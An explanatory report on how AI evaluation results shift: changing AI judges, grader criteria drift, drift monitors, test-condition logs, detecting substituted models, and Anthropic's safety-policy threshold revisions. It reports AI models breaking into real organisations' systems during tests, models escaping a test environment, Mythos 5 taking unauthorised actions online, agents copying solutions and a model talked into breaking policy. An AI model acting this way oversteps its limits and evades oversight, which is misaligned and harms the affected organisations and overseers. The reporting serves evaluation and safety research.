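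Their results show three problems that need different responses. If the new judge adds or subtracts roughly the same amount everywhere, recalibration is enough. If it changes the order of the proposals, no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order, and the evaluator has to re-grade the stored answers. If it stops distinguishing good proposals from bad ones, the evaluator shouldn't use it.

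When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge, it gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Its written comments were specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of them would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the judge prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the model could still tell good code from bad.

Qwen's new version was mainly more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation, so newer judges aren't always stricter. They aren't always better either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax and found only one robust gain, from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter model.

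### How often a judge disagrees with itself

An unchanged judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured this with practices borrowed from wargaming, where umpires have long had to rule on moves with no correct answer.

The data were 378 player actions from nine scripted games about an AI security incident. A player claims some chance of success, the umpire sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept every die roll and changed only the umpire. In one case the player claimed 60% and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

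The choice between Gemini and Claude Opus 5 explained 1.0% of the variance in the actions' chances of success. The choice between adjusting the rulebook's target and judging freely explained 0.2%, and the combination of model and method explained another 5.6%. Differences between the actions explained 34.0%, and the remaining 59.2% was unexplained.

The judge can matter more than the 1.0% suggests. Running a judge a second time changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when it could only adjust the rulebook's target, and 14% to 16% when it judged freely. Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more than a second free run did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight because most of the changes cancelled out.

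An auditor who finds that 15% of verdicts changed after an update therefore needs to know how many would have changed without one. Conversely, some of the apparent noise in Epstein's figures could come from an update, because the second runs took place six weeks after the first, on model names that the host could point to a different model.

The paper maps eleven wargaming practices onto AI evaluation. Its experiment varied only the method of judging, but its table marks four practices as tested and two as partly tested. Two of the four did poorly. The spread of opinion within the panel did not predict which rulings were unstable (a correlation of 0.02), and no judge chose the "not sure" option in 1,511 rulings. Counting the rulings behind each conclusion was more useful. A conclusion that rested on 15 rulings changed every time Epstein reran a judge, while one that rested on 190 changed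 in only one of the four reruns, and in only one game.

Epstein didn't test logging the reason for each verdict or having an outsider audit the log. The study had no human rulings for comparison, so it measures stability and can't show which judge was right. Epstein recommends that every AI-judged evaluation publish a statement covering the judge's full set-up, how much the judge disagrees with itself, and a human audit. In the paper's own statement, Epstein acknowledges that the study didn't record exact model versions or include a human audit.

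### ROSE's rule for replacing a judge

Few benchmarks publish a rule for when to change judges, but *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does. ROSE grades programs that turn ordinary questions into database queries. Each score has a tag naming the judge, such as o3-2504 for OpenAI's o3 model as released in April 2025. A new judge replaces the old one if and only if it agrees better with human experts on all four of ROSE's validation metrics. Earlier scores remain published under their original tag.

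The validation set has 585 queries, each marked right or wrong by two experts who agreed on the label. The metrics are accuracy, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance), the Matthews correlation coefficient, and F1, which combines the share of accepted queries that are right with the share of right queries the judge accepts.

Requiring all four metrics prevents a maintainer from picking whichever one favours a new judge. The published figures imply that the experts accepted 426 of the 585 queries. A useless judge that accepted every query would therefore have an accuracy of 73% and an F1 of 84%, but a kappa of zero. That F1 is higher than the 83% that FLEX, an earlier AI-judged metric, reached with the same o3 model. The tags prevent anyone from mistaking a change of judge for progress by the programs under test.

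But the rule has gaps. All four metrics come from the same 585 verdicts, so they are far from independent tests. The rule also sets no minimum margin. The current judge gets 537 queries right, and a candidate that got those and one more right would qualify, even though a second run might reverse the result. The tag omits the judge prompt and settings. If OpenAI withdrew o3 before a better candidate appeared, as happened to Sonnet 4 in the essay study, the rule would leave ROSE without a judge for new entries.

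The validation set can also become outdated. Its queries came from systems dated between November 2023 and May 2025, and newer models write different queries. GPT-5's queries return the same result as the reference answer only 56% of the time, yet ROSE accepts 89% of them. The judge's decisions therefore matter most for queries unlike those used to validate it. A candidate that wins on the old queries could still be worse on newer ones.

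The experts' labels can even give a careless judge a higher score than a careful one. When Pei and colleagues examined 29 disagreements between ROSE and the experts, about half concerned queries that gave the right answer only because of the data that happened to be in the database. One query counted loans when the question asked about accounts, which gives the wrong answer if an account has two loans. The experts accepted that query, and ROSE rejected it.

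ROSE would be safer if its maintainers required a minimum margin and repeated runs, and regularly added newly labelled queries from current systems. They would have to test both judges on the enlarged set. They could also re-grade old entries with the new judge and publish both scores. At o3's cost of 0.7 cents per query, re-grading all 19 systems on the 500-question benchmark would cost about $67.

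### Graders who revise their criteria as they read

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine professionals use a tool for building automatic graders. The task was to check a model's lists of well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. Grading the lists led participants to change the criteria they were using to grade them.

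Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

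The study was small and used one short task, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) tested for criteria drift with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people. The participants wrote criteria after reading a prompt, then revised them after reading three answers. One dietitian added a ban on paleo diets and carb cycling after a model recommended them. Other new criteria described something the answers already did well, such as using bullet points.

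The researchers ask whether this is real drift or overfitting to the answers people happened to see. Their design can't separate the two, because they asked everyone to refine or add criteria at the second stage and had no comparison group that revisited their criteria without seeing any answers. The dietitian's ban looks like expert knowledge that the answer brought to mind, whereas the bullet points could easily have been different with three other answers.

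In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the written criteria but not clearly more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to treat answers with more sources as more credible.

Graders who must keep their original criteria will knowingly give some wrong verdicts. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. But if graders may revise the criteria as they go, the same answer can fail early in the grading and pass later. When they grade all of one model's answers before starting on another's, the second model may win only because the criteria became more lenient.

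### Logged revisions, re-grading and anchor items

Graders can still revise their criteria as they learn if they record each revision and the answer that prompted it. They should then re-grade the earlier answers under the final criteria and keep both verdicts. Mixing the models' answers in random order limits the damage from unnoticed drift. Graders should also develop the criteria on a trial batch and leave those answers out of the final score, since criteria fitted to particular answers will unfairly raise or lower those answers' scores.

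Anchor items, which are fixed answers that the evaluator resubmits for grading at intervals, help detect drift in both people and AI judges. For human graders, a supervisor can include a few old answers in each new batch without identifying them. For an AI judge, the anchors have fixed human scores. If the product under test gets worse, its new answers score lower but the anchors don't, so a change in the anchors' scores means the judge has changed.

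Li turned this into an alarm that runs continuously. Each time the judge re-marks an anchor, the monitor computes the rescaled difference g = (y − h + 1)/2 between the judge's score y and the human score h, and compares it with q, the average value of g when monitoring began. The evidence for harsher marking starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 1 + λ(q − g) after each anchor, where λ is a bet size based only on earlier anchors. The monitor also runs a mirror-image calculation to detect more lenient marking.

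If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The monitor does ten such calculations, one for each of two directions in five kinds of score, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long it runs. A common alternative repeats an ordinary 5% significance test after every new observation. In Li's simulations, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

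Detection depends heavily on the number of anchors and how often they are re-marked. With 200 anchors and one re-marked after every five ordinary items, the monitor detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset. With 50 anchors and one check per 20 items, it detected the switch in four runs. An evaluator who knows when the switch happens can use fewer anchors by comparing the two versions' marks on the same essays. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the 19-point Opus change needed about 100.

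Anchors should also resemble the material the judge will mark. Gemma's new version looked clearly stricter on the anchors Zhang and Yang chose, but on the wider pool of proposals the difference was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

The human marks on the anchors reflect the graders' criteria at the time. If the graders later revise those criteria, they also have to re-mark the anchors, or the alarm will go off when the judge correctly applies the new standard.

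## Recording the conditions under which a model was tested

A model's score on the same items, marked by the same grader, can change when the model has more time, different tools or an internet connection. No single organisation controls all the operating conditions. The evaluator usually sets the token budget, the host chooses the numerical precision at which the model runs, and the developer decides which safety filters are on.

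### Eight conditions that move scores

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which something other than ability had raised or lowered an agent's score. They read hundreds of public logs and checked their findings against reports from several evaluators. Most examples in the right-hand column below come from their collection.

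| Condition | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model build | Dated version or hash of the weights, host, numerical precision | Hosts can serve different versions under one name |
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the task) | Full text, including anything the host adds | Instructions from the benchmark, scaffold and provider can conflict |
| Scaffold | Name and code version | Some models do worse in open-source scaffolds because of how their developers trained them |
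| Tools | List, versions and error messages | Adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10% |
| Token and time budget | The limits, and which runs reached them | In cyberattack tests, performance kept rising as token use grew by orders of magnitude |
| Number of attempts | Runs per task and the rule for combining them | Passing five times out of five is much harder than passing once |
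| Safeguards | Each filter, whether it was on, and the model's safety training | Graders often count a refusal as a failure |
| Network access | The intended setting and the result of a connection test | Agents have found the answers to security challenges on blogs |

It also helps to record what the evaluator tells the model about the test. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), agents attempted the 40 hacking challenges of the Cybench benchmark inside a Linux container, with a command shell and Python. Their instructions described the work as cybersecurity tasks but didn't mention an evaluation.

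### What an Inspect log contains

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source harness, saves a log of each evaluation it runs. These are its main fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `status` | Whether the evaluation finished, failed or was still running, or someone cancelled it |
| `eval` | Task and version, dataset, model name and settings, limits, sandbox (the isolated computer the agent works in), software packages and code version |
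| `plan` | The steps that make up the scaffold, with their settings |
| `results` | Headline metrics, and how many samples the evaluation included and completed |
| `stats` | Start and end times, and tokens used by each model |
| `error` | The error that stopped the evaluation, if there was one |
| `samples` | One entry for each attempt at each item |

A sample entry holds the item's identifier, the attempt number, the input, the reference answer, the messages, the final output and the scores. It also records token use, elapsed time, any error and any limit that ended the attempt. A separate event list records the model calls and tool calls in order.

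These fields let a reader distinguish between failures with the same final score. Suppose two agents both get zero on an item. If one entry shows that the run stopped at the token limit and the other contains a complete but wrong answer, a larger token budget might help the first agent but probably not the second.

The harness can't record some test conditions. The model name in `eval` is the one the user requested, which may be an alias. The sandbox entry identifies a container and its configuration, but trying to reach an outside address gives stronger evidence of whether the container had network access. The log also omits filters or instructions that a provider applies on its own servers. Evaluators can test the connection themselves at the start of each run and save the result, but they need the provider's help to identify the model behind an alias and any filters or instructions applied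 on the provider's servers.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

In January 2026, METR replaced Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, with Inspect. It changed its task suite at the same time, so it needed a separate comparison to find the effect of the harness. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports the time horizons of five models that attempted the old tasks under both harnesses. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

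| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

METR then compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, including Sonnet 4.5, despite its 42-minute gain. A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so a few long tasks can probably shift it a lot without changing the average score much.

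Only three tasks differed significantly between harnesses, no more than chance would produce in a suite of 170. METR suspects that GPT-4o and o3 were sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, which changed along with the harness. The comparison measures the combined effect of these changes, so it can't isolate the effect of the prompts.

On the new task suite, the differences nearly disappeared. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes under Vivaria and 5 under Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. METR could make these comparisons because it still had a working copy of the old harness and access to the models. It had tested two older models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks under Vivaria before their provider retired them, so, as METR notes, the published estimates for those two models combine new tasks with the old harness.

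### When the tested model was not the released one

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. An unreleased version tuned for conversation had earned that rank. LMArena later tested the public version, which ranked about 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it updated its own policies.

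The same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that LMArena had let some developers test many variants privately and choose which to publish, and that Meta had tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. Choosing the best of many results favours lucky ones. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. New votes would gradually remove that advantage, but a launch announcement uses the early score.

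OpenAI's o3 scores showed a similar gap, with more possible causes. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different subset of the problems. The released o3 was also a different build from the one announced in December. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each of these factors contributed to the gap of about 15 points.

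Labelling has since improved in places, such as for the OSWorld score on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Readers still have to trust that the public model is the one the developer tested.

### Detecting a substituted model from its answers

When an evaluator reaches a model through an API, the host might answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one advertised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detecting this substitution as a statistical test of whether the answers come from the advertised model. The substitute could be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant or an unrelated model.

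The difficulty is that honest hosts also differ. They choose their own settings for randomness and repetition, and some add a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this in four steps:

1. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, typically 200, and collects one answer to each.
2. Running its own copy of the advertised model, the auditor computes how surprising each answer is: z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √Σσ<sub>t</sub>². Here s<sub>t</sub> is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to token t, H<sub>t</sub> is the value expected at that point, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is its variance.
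3. An honest host's settings tend to shift all the answers together. The auditor removes most of that shift by choosing the one temperature (the setting for randomness) that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero.
4. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the host if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest hosts with 16 to 19 different configurations and takes the highest of their 95th percentiles.

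If honest scores followed a normal curve exactly, only about one answer in 740 would score above 3. A substitute model's answers can stay surprising at every temperature, so even a small share of them raises the number of scores above 3.

The researchers tried the test on 26 endpoints they had classed as honest, serving two open-weight models. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then simulated hosts that answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these hosts in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

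The test failed badly in one case that matters to evaluators. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served by Qwen's own developer at default settings, the test never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and it detected only 7% of hosts at a 25% substitution. When the same release came from another provider, the test detected 69% of hosts at a 10% substitution. Detection therefore depends on how the substitute is served as well as which model it is.

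A flagged host also needs a repeat test before anyone accuses it. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, an honest host that faced an independent audit every month would have about a 58% chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

Older tests may be weaker than they first appeared. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reported greater power than earlier methods at detecting a compressed version of Gemma. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, an adapted version of that test caught none of the 10% substitutions, because its threshold had to allow for the whole range of honest configurations. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but a test calibrated to one honest set-up will tend to flag others. The 2025 paper also warns that a host could recognise unusual audit prompts and send only those to the right model. *API-TAIL* reduces that risk by using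 ordinary conversations, code and mathematics as prompts.

Even a perfect version of this test would not flag differences in system prompts and repetition settings, which can change a benchmark score. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Repeating test prompts on those models can show that something changed, but not which build answered.

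### Failed and missing runs

A published score also depends on how the harness scores attempts that crash. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed, 20 fail and 20 crash. The score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if the harness drops them.

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories in *Rollout Cards* and found that none reported failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. They counted one repository twice because it handles failures in two ways, which gives 51 entries. In 31 entries the software dropped failures without a visible count, in 11 it included them in the score, and in nine it logged them elsewhere. The audit covers what the code does, not how often runs fail in practice.

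The same study found 37 cases in which two pieces of software gave different success rates, costs or times for comparable work. One model, LLaMA-65B, scored 63.7 on the MMLU knowledge test with one group's code and 48.8 with another's. The two programs used different prompt templates and extracted answers differently.

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each result. The card contains the full record of each attempt, including the task, actions, timing and failures, together with the rule that turned those records into a score. A "drops manifest" lists what the score left out. Other researchers can then use the preserved attempts to study new questions without paying for new runs. When Masters and colleagues reanalysed public records from GAP, a test of tool safety, they found forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses that GAP had certified as safe.

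Rollout cards wouldn't have revealed Meta's 27 private variants unless Meta had published a card for each. To catch selective publication, someone has to register runs before their results are known, or the testing site has to disclose how many runs took place.

### What reading the logs adds

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to read logs as well as keep them, because a pass or fail can't show how an agent reached its result. An agent may have passed by copying the solution from a code repository's history, or failed because a tool was broken. They want each log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision along with the agent's work.

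The researchers tested the approach on 13 models' attempts at the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark behind the HAL dispute. AI judges read the logs, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that models had achieved this on fewer than 2% of the removed tasks. That is consistent with the tasks being broken, but removing hard, fair tasks would also have raised the average. The search also began with tasks that almost every agent failed. The case for the 40% therefore depends on the manual checks.

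The logs also showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even with better benchmarks, evaluators would still need to check logs, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. A harder problem is that people can't read millions of lines, so they use AI judges, whose errors also need checking. The argument for using AI judges anyway is that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and cheaper than running more tests. That is plausible for behaviour the evaluator already knows to look for, but rare and unexpected events are much easier to miss, as Anthropic found in 2026.

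### The simulation that was connected to the internet

In four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models actually had internet access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

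Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the outside firm Irregular provided the test environments. Anthropic says the prompt was its own and attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed that the prompt was false.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was unintentionally available and adds that its engineers had chosen a fictional company name that happened to match a real domain. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic's July report describes a different scenario for each of three incidents. Irregular's account concentrates on one incident, which may explain the difference. Neither company identifies the setting that left the connection open or the person who should have checked it. An outsider can therefore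 tell that the environment came from Irregular and the prompt from Anthropic, but not who made the mistake.

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its models had escaped from a test environment. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

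Evidence of the incidents had been in the logs for about six months. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of attacks the models were supposed to carry out, so an ordinary security monitor would have raised constant alarms.

The false prompt also made the models' behaviour hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic said the models had believed they were attacking simulated systems. It withdrew that claim in September because the claim had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers edited the Claude Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet and resumed the run, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

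These tests also show why "safeguards off" is too vague for a log entry. The models ran without the filters that block misuse of the public versions, but they still had their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests models with less safety training, and the two set-ups could produce very different results.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, monitor runs live and state which targets are in scope, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is an instruction, so it can't become false if someone leaves a connection open. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and agree on it with the customer.

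In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A log should record the intended setting as well as the actual one, because "internet: on" alone wouldn't show whether the access was deliberate or a mistake.

### An election test through the developer interface

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story, reports that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates shortly before the US midterm elections. Part of the evidence came from a test of seven chatbots that Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of all answers about voting logistics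 in October were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of Claude's.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

The objection is right that the conditions differed, but it doesn't establish that the difference caused the errors. IFPG's comparison is better evidence of that, if it covered the same questions on the same dates. Publishing the paired answers would let readers check. Repeating the test on the website now wouldn't settle the matter, because Anthropic recently changed the website's default instructions to Claude about requests for voting advice.

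About 50 experts had also used developer interfaces when they tested five models on election questions in January 2024. They warned readers in the Las Vegas Sun that the web chatbots might answer differently. IFPG was responsible for recording which interface it used for each answer, but only Anthropic could say which safeguards applied to that interface.

### What only the developer or the deployer can record

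A deployer is a company that puts a model into a product or uses it in its own work.

| Only the developer can record | Only the deployer can record |
|---|---|
| Which closed-model build a name referred to on a given day | The system prompt, tools and documents it added, as its product actually used them |
| Hidden instructions and filters on the developer's servers | Who used the product and for what |
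| Changes to the model's training | Which answers staff corrected or rejected |
| Unreleased variants it tested and the scores it didn't publish | What happened after someone acted on an answer |

If another company hosts an open-weight model, the host has to record the precision and settings. The evaluator is still responsible for the run log and for checking the conditions it can observe.

A developer's test can't replace the deployer's records. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives the example of legal-research products that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented information), citing the products' design. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. Lawyers might catch some of those errors before they reach a client, but a firm can find out how many only if it records its lawyers' corrections.

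The developer's record of changes and the deployer's log are most useful when someone can match them. A developer could attach a build identifier to every answer and publish a dated notice whenever the model or its filters change. The deployer would store the identifier in its own log. If errors doubled in June, the deployer could check whether the build had changed before blaming its prompt, documents or users.

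## Changing the danger thresholds in company safety frameworks

At a company with a safety framework, a score's effect on a model's release depends on the framework's capability thresholds, so even a complete record of the test conditions isn't enough to determine it. The company usually writes these thresholds itself, and it would have to pay for stronger safeguards if a model reached them.

### From a test result to a decision

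Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, contains four thresholds. One concerns AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic's specialists use substitutes, such as quick tests of biological knowledge, and then draft a risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

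Deciding whether test results show that a model has reached a threshold takes a lot of judgement. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low (Anthropic, 2026). But those tests alone didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

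A developer has an interest in how these questions are answered. Stronger safeguards cost money, can block legitimate users and may delay a release. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned in November 2026 to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. A threshold that forced it to stop releasing models would have been very expensive. Anthropic also had some incentive to report crossings, because it had hoped to use each one as evidence when urging governments and rivals to act.

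### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic has amended its policy eight times. The policy's changelog describes each amendment, and for some of them Anthropic's website links a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. The last column below shows which versions had a redline on the policy page updated in May (Anthropic, 2026) or, for version 3.4, on the page updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

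| Version | In force from | Main changes | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original policy | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Affirmative case instead of tests named in advance; new AI-research threshold | No |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI-research threshold split into two levels | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Yes |
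| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | No |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI-research threshold reworded | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers over outside review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised | Yes |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI-research threshold revised again; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted risk reports | Yes |

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

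### The affirmative case of 2024

Under version 1.0, Anthropic named its tests in advance. Version 2.0 instead required it to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

The change had an advantage, since Anthropic now had to argue that a model was safe even if no particular test had shown it to be dangerous. But outsiders could no longer compare a score with a trigger published before the test, which had been close to pre-registration. Instead, they had to judge the quality of Anthropic's argument for themselves.

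Other parts of the policy became looser at the same time. The time-based interval between full assessments went from three months to six. Anthropic replaced some numerical rules with general ones. The 1% of computing power to be spent on drawing out a model's abilities and the sixfold safety buffer were among the numbers removed. Anthropic also downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching that threshold had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but would now trigger more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said the abilities it had originally described didn't need ASL-3 protection.

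With the new version, Anthropic published a list of cases where it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, though it considered the wording ambiguous about whether an amendment was required. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had posed minimal risk at most.

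Few companies publish a list of their lapses, and these lapses do look small. But Anthropic responded to the late evaluations partly by doubling the interval between evaluations, and to the missing buffer by relaxing the requirement for one. When a company loosens a rule, its compliance record can improve without any change in practice.

### Eight days before ASL-3

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights. The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning certain employees under a foreign government's control. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. On 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.

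Anthropic explained in the changelog that the biological danger ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of talking the model past its safeguards on any subject, than from theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

That is a fair argument about which route is more likely, though a single thief who posted the weights online would also give many people a model without safeguards. Given the timing, it matters more that Anthropic didn't state in the changelog whether its security would have met the old wording on 22 May. The amendment was a minor cleanup if it would have, but if not, Anthropic lowered the standard just before it had to meet it.

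### The rewrite of February 2026

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in its general form.

For each threshold, the new policy lists safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The two lists can differ widely. For a model that can automate AI research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require controls that bind the chief executive too. Anthropic's own list includes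 ambitious security research, central logs of critical development work, systematic checks of the model's behaviour, and published risk reports.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the AI-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Both situations require Anthropic to know a good deal about competitors' unreleased work, and it concedes that it often won't know enough.

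Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results made a weak case for others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, the safeguards needed at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had found the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

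The timing again invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI-research thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. The rewrite left no separate threshold for entry-level work, though part of the same danger now comes under a threshold for misaligned systems that could sabotage an AI company from within.

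### Three wordings of the AI-research threshold

The threshold for automated AI research is meant to mark the point where AI systems start to improve AI so quickly that all the other dangers could soon follow. Anthropic has worded it three ways since February.

Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified the first meaning. The original phrase fits that meaning better, so calling the edit a clarification was reasonable, but the choice matters a great deal because doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling productivity.

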